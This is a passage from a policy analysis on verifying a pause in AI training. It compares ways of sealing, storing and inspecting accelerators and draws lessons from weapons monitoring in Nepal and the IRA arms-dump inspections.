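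The Maoists registered 3,475 weapons, according to the United Nations (2007), but UN News' *Completing registration of Nepal Army weapons, UN ends first phase of process* implies that only 2,855 went into their containers. The other 620, or 18%, were evidently exempted for guards and party leaders. The agreement allowed guards 30 guns at each main camp and 15 at each of 21 smaller ones, or 525 in total. If governments similarly exempted 18% of the accelerators at a 100,000-chip site for hospitals and other essential users, the exempted chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 26 days.

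The UN also learned nothing from the containers about weapons the Maoists had not declared. UN News' *UN in Nepal concerned at reports that Maoists retain arms* describes reports of guns and fighters outside the camps, which the Maoist leaders denied. The UN had registered about 31,000 people in the camps, or nine for every declared weapon. Some may never have had a gun, but the ratio was a good reason to keep looking for undeclared weapons.

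The UN's departure was another weak point. Ten days before its mandate ended in January 2011, the parties had not agreed who would take over the monitoring, and the UN warned that it would remove its equipment. They reached a deal in the last hours, and UN News' *Nepal* (2011) reports that the deal made it possible for the UN to lend the government its cameras. In September the Maoists handed the keys to a committee of several parties, according to The Hindu. The Nepal Army took over the camps and more than 3,000 stored weapons in April 2012. An agreement on AI chips should name a successor custodian at the start and let it keep the monitoring equipment.

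The Irish Republican Army (IRA) gave outsiders much less. In June 2000, it let Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and the South African politician Cyril Ramaphosa inspect some of its secret arms dumps. *Ramaphosa's long journey into Irish history* (O'Kane, 2000) reports that the IRA drove them to three dumps in a vehicle with blacked-out windows. The Irish Times' *Arms inspectors resign* gives the number as two. *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2000) says only that the two men inspected "a number of" dumps and made sure that nobody could use the weapons without their detecting it.

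When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the inspection had produced a detailed list of weapons, the minister repeated the inspectors' general assurance (Hansard, 2000). The inspectors returned in October 2000, but an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease restricted travel and delayed their next visit until May 2001. They found no sign of tampering on that visit (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2001, *Report on the Third Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps*). In October 2001 the IRA put some of its arms permanently beyond use, and the inspectors' work ended.

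The visits to IRA arms dumps helped build confidence for a later step, but they could not show how many weapons the IRA had elsewhere. If a government opened a few secret chip stores to inspectors in the same way, its rival would have little reason to keep its own chips off. The seven-month gap between visits would also be far too long for accelerators, unless the containers sent data to the inspectorate between visits.

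An on-site store with door alarms and cameras like Nepal's, a full register and a remote link could work much better than the IRA's dumps. It would also make a strict detection goal practical. If one inspector can check 40 container seals a day, two could check all 80 in a day. That is about as much work as checking a sample of 43 sealed racks, but it covers every accelerator at the site. Inspectors would still have to count the trays carefully as the containers were loaded.

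The next table compares the arrangements at a site with 100,000 accelerators. It assumes that a crew can pack or refit the trays from five racks a day, or half that many in the slower restart estimate, and that 20 such sites share each depot. The other assumptions are unchanged.

| Arrangement | Inspector-days to set up | Inspector-days per year | Days to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed racks | 69 | 98 | 13 to 60 |
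| Sealed racks, switch trays elsewhere | 208 | 98, plus visits to the parts store | 14 to 62 |
| Compute trays in containers on site | 280 | 96 | 26 to 114 |
| Whole racks in a shared depot | 382 | 35 | 30 to 128 |

Storing the removed accelerator trays in containers on site gives more than three quarters of the restart delay of a domestic depot, because most of the delay comes from reinstalling the trays rather than transporting them. But a host that broke into the containers would not need trucks, so satellite images would show little until the data hall warmed up, and the other governments would depend on the containers' alarm. The trays would also be already packed, which would make them easier to steal, so the site would need guards as good as a depot's.

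### Sealing large sites and emptying small ones

A custodian could also treat large and small sites differently, much as the MIRI draft does for chips that stay in use. Suppose a country has one campus with 100,000 GPUs and 200 other sites with 500 each. If all are in 72-GPU racks, the campus has 1,389 racks and each small site has seven.

The figures below use the earlier effort formula, with monthly visits to every site and the same goal of noticing 72 missing racks.

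| Inspector-days | Set-up | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal all 201 sites | 140 | 14,700 | 43,700 |
| Move everything to one depot | 770 | 1,000 | 1,460 |
| Seal the campus, move the rest to a depot | 450 | 760 | 1,370 |
| Seal the campus, move the rest into a store there | 450 | 580 | 830 |

Nearly all the effort of sealing every site goes into traveling to the small ones. Inspectors could travel less by visiting a random 37 of the 200 small sites each month. If someone had emptied 11 of them, the inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting it. These visits would still take about 2,800 inspector-days a year, so moving the small sites' racks to a depot would save effort after about six weeks.

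Small sites are also harder to watch from above. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Seven racks draw less than 1 megawatt, so a site that small could restart unnoticed if its sensors failed. A restart of the whole campus would be much easier to see.

Staffing one guard post at each of the 200 sites would take about 1,000 guards, compared with 20 at a depot. Each site's accelerators would be worth about $21 million at B300 prices, and a thief who took them all could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about three months. The accelerators would be exposed on the road to a depot, but seven racks fit on one truck, so each site would need only one escorted trip.

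Owners of small sites would wait longer to restart than if their racks had stayed in place. Reinstalling 1,400 racks and checking their coolant and power would take 490 to 980 crew-days, or 10 to 20 days for 50 crews. Universities and small cloud companies might have to wait behind larger customers for those crews, so the agreement could reserve some crews for them.

Storing the small sites' racks on the campus would be the cheapest option, but it would put all the country's chips in one place and give the campus owner custody of its competitors' property. A separate building with its own guards would reduce the second problem. Neither version would slow a breakout much, because the sealed campus could still restart within weeks. Sending the campus's switches abroad would address that more directly than moving the small sites.

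### Starting with seals and moving later

Governments may not know at the start whether a pause will last three months or three years. They could seal every site first, then empty the small ones over the next few weeks and the large ones only if the pause continued. Sealing is quick, so little work would be wasted if crews later removed the racks. Delaying removal would also give the custodian time to train inspectors, order crates and prepare depots.

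A small site should move its racks soon, because supervising the removal of seven racks and checking them on arrival takes about two inspector-days, while the fixed work of one monthly visit takes six. Crews could collect the racks when the inspectors make their first return visit. Inspection effort is no reason to hurry at the campus. Its racks would be moved to gain warning time, or because the owner could no longer maintain or guard the hall.

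The main danger of sealing the accelerators first and moving them later is that the move never happens. A host government that has second thoughts about the pause can refuse to let the racks leave, which keeps them where they can be restarted fastest. North Korea used its unfinished disablement steps as bargaining tools in this way. The parties could set the moving date in advance, for example one year after the stop order, and require both governments to agree to any postponement. The depots would have to be ready by then, even if they were never used.

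The two sides could exchange truck schedules and routes and move their accelerators in matching steps, so that neither mistakes the other's shipments for an attempt to break the agreement. In each step, both sides would move a tenth of their large-site computing power in the same week. If one side stopped, the other would be at most one step ahead.
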